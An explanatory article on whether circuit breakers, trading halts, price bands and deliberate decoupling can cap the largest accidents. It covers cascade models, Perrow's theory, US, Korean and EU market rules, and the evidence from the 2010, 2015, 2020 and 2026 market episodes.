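# Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling: can they cap the worst accidents?

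## What does it mean to cap the size of the worst accidents?

A circuit breaker, in the general sense, is a preset rule that automatically interrupts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A household breaker cuts the current when a wire carries too much. Stock exchanges stop trading after a steep fall in prices. Power grids disconnect customers or split into separate areas when supply and demand no longer balance, and online services refuse requests when too many arrive. All of these rules are meant to limit cascades, in which each failure helps cause the next.

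US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady had argued for planning halts in advance, because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of exchanges and trading firms, quotes this line. The hope is that such rules will keep a bad day from becoming a ruinous one. A mechanism could do that by limiting the largest accidents, even if it prevented no small ones.

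### Rarer, smaller or truncated

An exceedance curve is a standard way to describe accident sizes. It gives, for each size, the chance that an accident is larger. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, drew such curves for five US electricity distributors from 6 to 17 years of outage records. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the part of each curve that covers large events is close to a straight line. On that line, the chance that a large event costs more than c is (c/c₀)^−α, where c₀ is the cost at which "large" begins and α is the steepness of the line.

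At one of the utilities, α was 0.75, so an event ten times as costly is only about 5.6 times as rare. Each tenfold costlier class of events therefore adds more to the total cost than the class below it. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, the tail being the rare, very large events. Four of the five utilities had an α of 1 or less, which makes the average cost of a large event infinite unless something caps it. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) adds that the largest single event dominates any sum of such costs, and that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

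One way for a utility to reduce the damage from this tail is to make accidents rarer, for example by trimming the trees near its lines. Halving the number of accidents halves the yearly rate at every size and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. Another way is to make every accident smaller by building sturdier lines, so that each storm breaks fewer of them. On a straight-line tail, these two improvements are hard to tell apart. With α at 0.75, halving the size of every accident reduces the number of large ones by as much as making all accidents 40% rarer. In both cases the line still extends towards sizes that nobody has seen.

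Truncation means placing an upper limit on how large an accident can grow. Accidents smaller than the limit stay as common as before. Accidents at the limit become more common, because those that would have grown larger now stop there.

Accidents in any finite system already have a maximum size, the failure of everything in it, and a useful cap has to be well below that. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, put this maximum at very roughly 5,000 outages for a utility in the northeastern United States whose worst recorded event had 1,540.

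### Why Perrow's theory points to decoupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument for limiting the spread of failures, as well as addressing their causes, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four things went wrong. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the four produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the core melted.

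In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other through shared components, feedback loops and indirect measurements, along paths that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Coupling is how quickly and surely a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. A tightly coupled system has little slack, no time to delay and only one order in which things can happen. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are at least comprehensible. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, somebody finds a substitute. Perrow holds that a serious accident is "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that it is rare but built into the system.

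Complexity makes possible surprising combinations of failures that, by definition, nobody can list beforehand, and coupling lets them spread. The theory therefore leads to decoupling, which means deliberately weakening or cutting a link between parts, because an engineer can loosen a link without knowing which failure might otherwise spread through it. In one of Perrow's examples, air traffic became less tightly coupled once controllers could enforce separation rules and narrow lanes. In another, there is no engineering need to store spent fuel rods on top of a reactor. Perrow's advice for the most dangerous systems was to abandon them, scale them back sharply or redesign them with looser links, and to accept some loss of efficiency.

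Perrow also raised an objection that applies to circuit breakers. Safeguards add parts and rules, and the added complexity may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do with complex systems. In the rival approach, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, engineers identify hazards, the system states that come before a loss, and then design those states out or add controls that bring the system back to normal. Both camps can accept a circuit breaker, the first because it loosens the coupling between parts of a system and the second because it controls a hazard, but they would disagree about how far to trust it. As Perrow conceded, experience with the year-2000 computer bug gives the optimists some support, because many small systems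 failed but the failures stayed isolated, and the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### A pause, a limit on flow, separation

The simplest way to decouple is to pause. US stock markets stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close. A pause helps only if something improves while it lasts. For instance, traders who owe their brokers money may use the time to find cash, so the brokers don't have to sell the traders' shares into a falling market. If the selling pressure outlasts the pause, prices can keep falling. On 16 March 2020 the index kept falling after the halt, reaching 12.18% below the previous close, so the 7% trigger did not cap the loss.

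A limit on flow leaves the link open but narrows it. Online services do this with rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period. Grid operators do it by running power lines below full capacity.

Separation divides the system into parts that can fail independently. The standard example is a power grid that splits into islands, each able to balance its own supply and demand. Of the three methods, only separation sets a hard upper limit on the size of an accident, and a simple model of cascades shows why.

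### A model of how cascades grow

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, approximate a blackout as a branching process. One component fails and directly causes a random number of further failures. Each of those does the same, and the cascade ends when a generation of failures causes no more. The propagation rate, λ, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

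If λ is below 1, the expected sizes of successive generations are 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−λ). The mean cascade is therefore 2 failures at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 0.9. If λ is above 1, some cascades die out early and the rest take down much of the system, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes.

At exactly λ = 1, the tail is heavy. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when each failure has a small chance of affecting each of many other components. Then the probability of a cascade with exactly r failures is r^(r−1)e^(−r)/r!, which is close to 0.4/r^1.5 for large r. Summing these probabilities from s upwards shows that the chance of a cascade reaching size s is about 0.8/√s. So roughly 8% of cascades reach 100 failures, and 2.5% reach 1,000.

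Suppose a system of 1,000 components is split into ten unconnected groups of 100. Suppose also that failures spread as easily within each group as before, and that any cascade that would have spread beyond its group destroys the whole group.

| At λ = 1, one initial failure | One system of 1,000 | Ten groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching 10 failures | 26% | 26% |
| Chance of reaching 100 failures | 8% | 8% |
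| Chance of reaching 1,000 failures | 2.5% | 0 |
| Mean cascade size | about 50 | about 15 |

The split removes all cascades of more than 100 failures without affecting smaller ones, and that alone cuts the mean by roughly two thirds.

A limit on flow acts on λ instead. In the same model, lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 in the undivided system reduces the mean cascade to 10 failures, lower than the split achieves, and makes a cascade of 1,000 failures roughly a one-in-100,000 event. But someone has to keep λ at 0.9. Dobson and colleagues argue that λ rises with load, from below 1 in an idle system to above 1 in one where every component is at its limit. Keeping it down means moving less power through the grid, which costs operators money every day. The group boundary contains a cascade at any λ, provided it cuts every link.

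*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) compares the model with 8,864 line outages at one North American utility, grouped into 5,227 cascades. The average λ was only 0.29, far from critical, but it rose as cascades went on, from 0.18 in the first step to about 0.75 from the fifth step onwards. With λ varying in this way, the model reproduced the observed distribution of cascade sizes well. The paper also calculates that lowering λ at a single step does more to prevent long cascades if the step is an early one, so it matters how fast a mechanism acts. This calculation takes λ as given, but in some models frequent small interruptions change how often large ones occur.

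### When one cause strikes several groups

The cap in the example depends on the trouble starting in one place. Suppose a storm, or a faulty software update installed everywhere, knocks out one component in each of the ten groups. Each group still loses at most 100 components, but the expected total loss is now about 150 instead of 15, and there is a better than even chance that at least one group fails completely. If the same cause knocks out ten components in every group, each group has about two chances in three of failing completely, and the expected loss is around 850 of the 1,000 components. The walls between the groups hold in both cases, but they don't prevent these losses because the failures start inside every group.

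This is a numerical example of Perrow's "common-mode connections", which can be hard to spot. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems that control the water supply used to cool the data centres on which AI systems run. The water utility and the data centre are separate on an organisation chart, but a failure in either could bring down the other.

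### Why a cap is hard to prove

If a grid operator claims that a new mechanism prevents any blackout above a certain size, the claim needs to be confirmed with evidence. Small and medium-sized events are common enough to measure. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, found that only about 0.5% of cascades at one utility ran to ten or more generations, and that estimating that share to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 1,000 cascades. The utility had recorded 6,687 cascades in 14 years, so two or three years of data would be enough. The utility in Ahmad and Dobson's 2026 study had 558 events of ten or more outages in six years. Estimating a yearly index of such events to within about 10% takes roughly 200 events if the index averages the logarithms of their sizes, but nearly 1,100, or almost 12 years of records, if it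 adds up the sizes themselves.

These methods measure the slope of the tail, though, and don't show whether it ends at some limit, as a cap implies. The evidence for a cap is the absence of accidents above that limit. If blackouts that large used to come once in 20 years on average, then 20 years without one would occur by luck more than a third of the time even with no cap. It takes about 60 years without one to bring that chance down to 5%, and the grid will not stay the same for that long. Evidence is even harder to gather for markets, because large falls are so rare. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below the previous close.

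A second difficulty would remain even with more data. When prices steady after a halt, historical records cannot show what they would have done without it, as Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002) point out in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*. An automatic rule makes this worse because every day that reaches the trigger gets a halt. The days without a halt were all milder, so they cannot serve as a control group.

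The MWCB Working Group faced this problem when it studied the four halts of March 2020. It compared the halt days with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring, found that prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts "appear" to have calmed the market. They may have, but extreme turbulence tends to subside anyway, and the exchanges were judging their own rule.

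Researchers have tried two ways around the gap. The first is to study halts in single shares, where exchange officials have some discretion, which allows a closer comparison. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the UK government, describes a 1994 study by Lee, Ready and Seguin that matched each halt with a "pseudo halt", a similar price move in the same share that did not lead to a halt. Trading volume was higher after real halts than after pseudo halts for three days, and volatility was higher for one day. This is evidence against the idea that halts calm prices, but it is not decisive, because officials may have stepped in when the news was bigger than the price move suggested.

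The other way to study halts is to build a market in a laboratory. Ackert and colleagues ran nine of them, each with eight traders, mostly master's students, who bought and sold certificates worth $5.00 on average. In some periods two traders knew the true value. In others nobody did, so there was no reason for the price to move away from $5.00. Three of the markets closed for the rest of the period after a large price move, three paused for 30 seconds, and three never stopped. The interruptions did not keep prices near $5.00, and in the later periods prices strayed furthest in the markets with pauses. Ackert and colleagues suspect that the pause gave traders time to convince themselves that somebody else knew something. The experiment directly compares markets with and without halts, which historical data cannot do, but these were four-minute markets with no borrowed money, so it does not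 test whether a pause can interrupt forced selling.

### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

Direct proof is scarce, so judgements about a mechanism have to rest largely on how it works. Five questions cover most of what matters, and the US market-wide breaker, which has the longest public record, illustrates all of them.

1. What triggers it? In October 1997 the US rule still counted index points, and trading stopped after a fall of 350 points. By then that was only 4.54%, a drop the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Regulators' staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified stopping. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

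2. How fast does it act, compared with the cascade? In March 2020 an index recalculated every second set off the halt in shares automatically. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the same index stopped them by hand, after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

3. What does it cover? Activity can move to whatever stays open. When price limits stopped stock-index futures in Chicago in October 1989, Subrahmanyam notes, trading volume rose substantially on the New York Stock Exchange, which had not coordinated its own rules with them.

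4. What does a false halt cost? A false halt is an interruption when no dangerous cascade was under way. The cost depends largely on whether the system has a safe halted state, a condition in which it can stay stopped without serious harm. A stock market can usually stand still for 15 minutes. An aircraft in flight cannot.

5. How does the system restart? Whatever built up during the halt arrives at the same moment. Stock exchanges handle this with an auction that collects the waiting orders and looks for a single price to match them. In March 2020 every share in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Since October of that year the index futures have reopened five minutes before the shares, so that traders have a price to go by.

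## How do trading halts and price bands work?

The Brady task force argued for planned halts because sell orders on 19 October 1987 reached the exchanges faster than anyone could find buyers. During a pause, an exchange can publish how many shares are for sale, and investors willing to buy at a low price have time to hear of it and raise money. Brokers and clearing houses (which guarantee each trade if one side fails to pay) can collect margin, the cash traders must deposit against possible losses. Traders also have time to find and cancel mistaken orders. The task force regarded shares, options and index futures as in effect one market, so a halt in one made sense only if the others stopped too.

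### Halting the whole market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first rules in October 1988. Trading in all shares would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (roughly 12% at the time) below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (roughly 19%).

Exchanges and regulators have since changed nearly every number in the rule, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). They halved the length of halts in 1996, raised the triggers in 1997, and replaced them in 1998 with falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the market dropped 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. In 2012 the SEC approved lower triggers and shorter halts, which became permanent in March 2022.

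The current rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can happen in the last 35 minutes of trading, which start at 3:25 p.m. During that time the index could fall 19% without a market-wide halt.

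Only the 20% level limits a day's loss. The next morning, the exchanges open as usual and measure losses from the new, lower close, so 20% falls on two consecutive days would take the index down 36%.

All US exchanges have the same rule. MIAX Pearl (2026), one of the smaller ones, proposed moving it within its rulebook "without modification". The filing distinguishes two kinds of halt. An exchange with a technical fault can stop trading on its own systems while the others carry on, but a market-wide halt or a pause in a single share binds every US market. Such a halt officially begins when the exchange responsible declares it, even if the message reaches some markets late. Exchanges can then use the official start time to decide which trades made after it should stand.

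Traders can sell the whole market at once through index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, halts its US index futures and options when share trading halts, so that the selling doesn't move to futures. It also uses the same afternoon cut-off, applying only the 20% level from 2:25 to 3:00 p.m. Chicago time.

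CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes separate overnight limits for the futures. Prices cannot move more than 7% up or down, but trading stays open at the limit. A move of more than 3.5% within an hour causes a two-minute pause. The overnight limit was 5% until October 2020, when CME widened it to match the 7% trigger for shares. The MWCB Working Group reported that the futures had reached the 5% limit before three of the four halts of March 2020. A price stuck at a limit does not show how much further sellers expect the market to fall.

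### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide rule does not protect a share that collapses while the index holds up. During the Flash Crash, some shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges responded with breakers that paused trading in a single share after a sharp move, but these reacted only to trades that had already happened. In 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing them with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). LULD is meant to prevent the bad trades and has operated since April 2013.

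LULD starts from a reference price, the mean price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. Two data processors, which collect trades from all the exchanges, calculate this price continuously during the trading day and set a band around it. The band's width depends on the share's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 consists of the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and the more heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

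| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the band doubles in width for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares at $3 or less. Exchanges must block ordinary trades outside the band, but the auctions that open, reopen and close trading are exempt.

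If a share's price falls until the lowest offer to sell across all exchanges equals the lower edge of the band, the share enters a "limit state". The processors freeze the band, and a 15-second clock starts. If buyers take every share on offer at that price within the 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw, trading continues with a new band. A typing error or a momentary lack of buyers may therefore disrupt trading for only a few seconds. If the offers are still there after 15 seconds, the exchange on which the share has its main listing declares a five-minute pause, and trading in that share stops everywhere.

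Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. With an average of 43 per trading day, LULD pauses are routine, unlike market-wide halts. Around 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more.

During a pause, traders can still enter orders and see each other's. After five minutes, the main exchange tries to reopen the share with an auction. If buyers and sellers don't balance at a price within a set range, the exchange extends the pause. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017) describes a change that keeps the share paused everywhere until the main exchange has reopened it. The change was meant to prevent repeated pauses, in which a share reopens and stops again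 almost at once. However, if the main exchange cannot reopen the share because its systems have failed, trading may resume elsewhere after ten minutes at the earliest, with bands three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

The auction price becomes the new reference price. If the share reopens 15% lower, the new band sits around that lower price, and the share can fall further.

### What a moving band lets through

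The band follows the price, and a simplified version of the rule shows how a large move can stay inside it. In this version, the band extends 5% either side of the mean price of the previous five minutes and is recalculated continuously. In the example, a Tier 1 share has been trading at $100 and then falls steadily to $92 in four minutes. The last column gives the lower edge under the real rule, assuming evenly spaced trades.

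| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Mean of previous five minutes | Lower edge, simplified rule | Lower edge, real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98 | $99.80 | $94.81 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $96 | $99.20 | $94.24 | $95.00 |
| 3 | $94 | $98.20 | $93.29 | $94.05 (reached) |
| 4 | $92 | $96.80 | $91.96 | |

After four minutes, the five-minute window holds one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96, so its mean is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The share has lost 8% and trades at $92, still four cents above the edge, so trading does not pause. If the price kept falling at the same pace, it would reach the edge about five seconds later.

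The real rule is stricter in this case because its reference price moves in steps. The current plan, printed in full in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), changes the reference price only when the five-minute mean has moved at least 1% away from it, and each new reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. Here the reference price would stay at $100 for the first two and a quarter minutes and then drop to $99, which puts the lower edge at $94.05. The share reaches that price just before the three-minute mark. If buyers don't take all the shares on offer within 15 seconds, the pause begins.

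That result depends on trades being evenly spaced. The reference price is an average that counts each trade equally, so a rush of selling pulls it down faster. If trades came ten times as often during the fall as before it, the band would follow the price down, and the share would not reach the edge until about $92.18. The rule therefore lets the price fall somewhat further in a rush of selling than in a quiet decline of the same speed.

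A slower fall never reaches the band. With evenly spaced trades, a Tier 1 share that loses 1.5% of its value every minute always stays a little less than 5% below its reference price, even under the real rule. After half an hour it has lost 36% without a pause. If the whole market fell like that, the market-wide breaker would halt trading once it was down 7%, but a single company's shares could keep falling.

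This is partly deliberate. A company that has just lost its main customer may be worth 36% less, and a rule that held its price up would only make later buyers overpay. LULD combines bands with pauses so that prices can still move a lot when there is a reason. It limits how fast a price can move but sets no lowest price, so it does not cap losses.

### Bands for trading at night

The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported that no substantive changes to LULD took effect in 2025, and its review of the year found no need to adjust the existing bands. The committee worked mainly on rules for overnight trading that year. Major US exchanges planned to start overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Night markets have fewer buyers and sellers, so a single large order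 can move a price a long way. In a poll for MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025), 74% of the exchange's members who answered wanted LULD protections during all trading hours.

The interim rule in the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), dated 5 August, differs a good deal from the daytime one. Its bands stay fixed all night, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges base them on two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower edge is 20% below the lower price, and the upper edge is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $72 and $120 that night. For shares that close at $1 or more, each edge must also be at least $3 from its reference price.

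Trading does not pause when a share's price reaches the edge of the band. The exchanges expect too few orders at night for a reliable reopening auction, and without one they have no good way to restart trading. MEMX had also questioned whether halts add anything when the band is fixed. The main exchange can still choose to halt a share, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the band, but trading in that share then cannot resume until the night session ends.

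A fixed band does put a floor under the price, but only for seven hours. The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. and the daytime ones begin at 9:30, so there is no floor in between, when bad news is most likely to arrive. The exchanges chose 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to the results many companies publish early in the morning.

The exchanges estimate that the bands would affect about one stock or fund a night, accounting for less than 0.1% of trading volume, according to the SEC notice. They based the estimate on data from an existing overnight venue. They plan to propose a second version in time for the last quarter of 2027, probably with bands that move during the night.

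### Korea and Europe

South Korea's market-wide rule has three steps, like the US rule, but with different numbers. The steps are triggered by falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports a halt on 28 July, after the country's main share index had been down more than 8% for over a minute. Each of the first two steps stops trading for 20 minutes and then holds a 10-minute auction, so normal trading is suspended for half an hour, twice as long as in the basic US halt. The third step closes the market for the day.

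The one-minute condition guards against false halts by filtering out brief dips, but it also lets a real crash run for an extra minute. In the United States, the index needs to cross the threshold only once to trigger a halt. On 16 March 2020 it did so one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions.

Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in index futures. Program trading means buying or selling baskets of shares by computer, often to profit from a gap between futures and share prices. The sidecar cuts this link between the futures and share markets while other trading continues. In July, sell sidecars took effect on both Korean share markets before the main index reached its 8% trigger.

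European exchanges rely mostly on short interruptions in single shares. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires exchanges to be able to pause or restrict trading when a price moves sharply in a short time. Exchanges set their own thresholds, and there is no EU-wide halt tied to one index. Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic market in Frankfurt, checks each possible trade against two price ranges, one around the last traded price and one around the price of the last auction. If the trade would fall outside either range, Xetra triggers a volatility interruption, which switches the share to an auction for a few minutes.

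The range around the last auction price catches the slow fall that LULD misses. That range doesn't follow the price down, so a share losing 1.5% a minute would eventually reach its edge and trigger an auction. The auction then sets a new centre for the range and the fall can continue, but investors get a chance to buy along the way.

### Controls at the broker

All these rules act on orders that have reached an exchange, but other controls act earlier, at the firms that send them. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, in November 2010. Until then, some brokers had let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks that block orders before they leave if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if they look mistaken because of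 their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker sets the limits, so a check can be too loose to stop anything. The rule was already in force in August 2012, when faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

The EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm is RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. The message limit is a rate limit like those used by online services. Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has repeated the same strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch the algorithm off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

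RTS 6 also requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they are connected to. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem, but someone still has to read the alert and decide whether to use the kill function. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought the wrong shares still has to sell them.

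## Have trading halts stopped crashes?

Four episodes since 2010 have seriously tested trading halts: the Flash Crash, a disorderly market opening in August 2015, the pandemic sell-off of March 2020 and a series of steep falls in South Korea in 2026. The strongest evidence for halts is a five-second pause in 2010, when buyers had vanished but little else had changed. When prices fell because of bad news, as in 2020 and 2026, they often kept falling after trading resumed.

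### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling over worries about Greek debt when a fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes the next few minutes. The program based its selling rate on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 p.m., standing orders to buy the futures had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

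At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The software does this when stop orders are at risk of triggering one another. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally" that afternoon. CME has an interest in praising its own software, and the joint report is more careful, finding that selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Still, this is probably the best evidence that a halt has ever ended a crash, because the price turned within moments of the pause and nothing had happened in those moments to change what American companies were worth. But it is only one case, and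 the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers.

The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. This was partly because the trading firms that normally stand ready to buy had circuit breakers of their own, which stopped their systems when prices moved too far so that staff could check what was going on. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they took most of the buyers out of the market while the sellers stayed, whereas a coordinated halt stops both at once.

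Some sell orders then reached placeholder bids of a cent, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. The MWCB Working Group notes that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 price. No halt had prevented these trades. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel all of them, according to Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*.

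### 1,278 pauses in one morning

By August 2015, every US share had a price band. On Monday the 24th, after a steep fall in China, the US market opened with heavy selling. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main findings of the SEC staff's research note about that day. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below Friday's close.

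The bands led to 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds (ETFs) that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Those 327 products paused more than three times each on average, and 80% of all exchange-traded products did not pause at all.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning the dealers often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth. The New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Late openings can't fully explain the price gaps, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also fell far below the value of its holdings, which had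 all opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared funds that paused with otherwise similar ones that did not. Trading volume had spiked in the funds that paused, while dealers withdrew their orders. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were also more likely to pause, perhaps because investors used them to sell the whole market in a hurry.

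The pauses then slowed the recovery. About 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*). Suppose a heavily traded fund has holdings worth $100 but reopens at $70 because hardly anyone is bidding. Bands were twice their normal width in the first 15 minutes, so the fund could rise 10%, to $77, before the next pause. If it climbs quickly and each auction reopens it at the price it just reached, it pauses again at $84.70 and $93.17. Those three pauses keep the price wrong for at least 15 minutes, when dealers might have corrected it in seconds. They also give anyone about to sell at $77 a chance to reconsider.

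A reopening auction works only if buyers take part. Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that dealers had often stayed out of the auctions that day, which "perpetuated the cycle", in the words of *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary by the industry association SIFMA.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index understated the fall. The index used the latest price from each share's main exchange, or Friday's closing price if that exchange had not yet opened the share. It therefore showed a fall of 5.2%. At the prices of actual trades across all exchanges, the same shares were worth 8% less than on Friday, which was past the 7% trigger. A 15-minute halt might have given the New York exchange time to finish opening its shares, but it might also have delayed a recovery that took only minutes.

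### Repairs after 2015

The index provider switched to prices from all exchanges, which the Working Group thinks helped the breaker to work properly in March 2020.

Two further repairs dealt with the bands. When a share opened without a trade, the first band used to be set around the midpoint between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, which could be absurd when those prices were far apart. An order in the Federal Register (2016) changed the reference price in such cases to the previous day's close, which the exchanges have used since. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) approved the present rule that the main exchange reopens a share first. Under the same order, if the main exchange cannot produce a usable reopening price, the new band is set around the edge of the old one, since that is probably closest to the latest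 trades.

A committee advising the SEC had recommended a bigger change, which was to let shares that reach the edge of a band keep trading inside it without a pause. The fund company Vanguard and the investment funds' trade association both supported the new reopening rules, and one of them urged the SEC to adopt those rules before considering the committee's idea. The overnight rule of 2026 is close to the committee's recommendation.

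In March 2020, two of the main exchanges for ETFs extended a reopening auction if the price fell outside a set range. Nasdaq adopted extensions only later. Funds without the extension were more likely to pause again within both five and 30 minutes of reopening. The funds on different exchanges may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that some repeated pauses come from a poor restart and are avoidable.

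### Four halts in ten days

In March 2020 the whole US market stopped four times. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

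The S&P 500 fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the 7% trigger. On the first two days prices rose briefly after trading resumed, then fell again. On 16 March the market recovered during the day but fell again in the last 35 minutes. 18 March was the only day when a large recovery lasted until the close, and it came after the index had fallen by almost another three percentage points.

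None of the declines reached the second trigger at 13%. Their low points were spread between 8% and 12%, and there is no way to know how far the index would have fallen without the halts. The larger swings followed the news. For example, the index gained 6% on 17 March after the Federal Reserve announced support for short-term lending and the White House backed payments to households.

The Working Group that judged these halts favourably was made up of people who run or trade on the market. It included the exchanges, FINRA (the brokers' own regulator), and advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. They know more than most outsiders about how trading works, but the group included no academic researchers.

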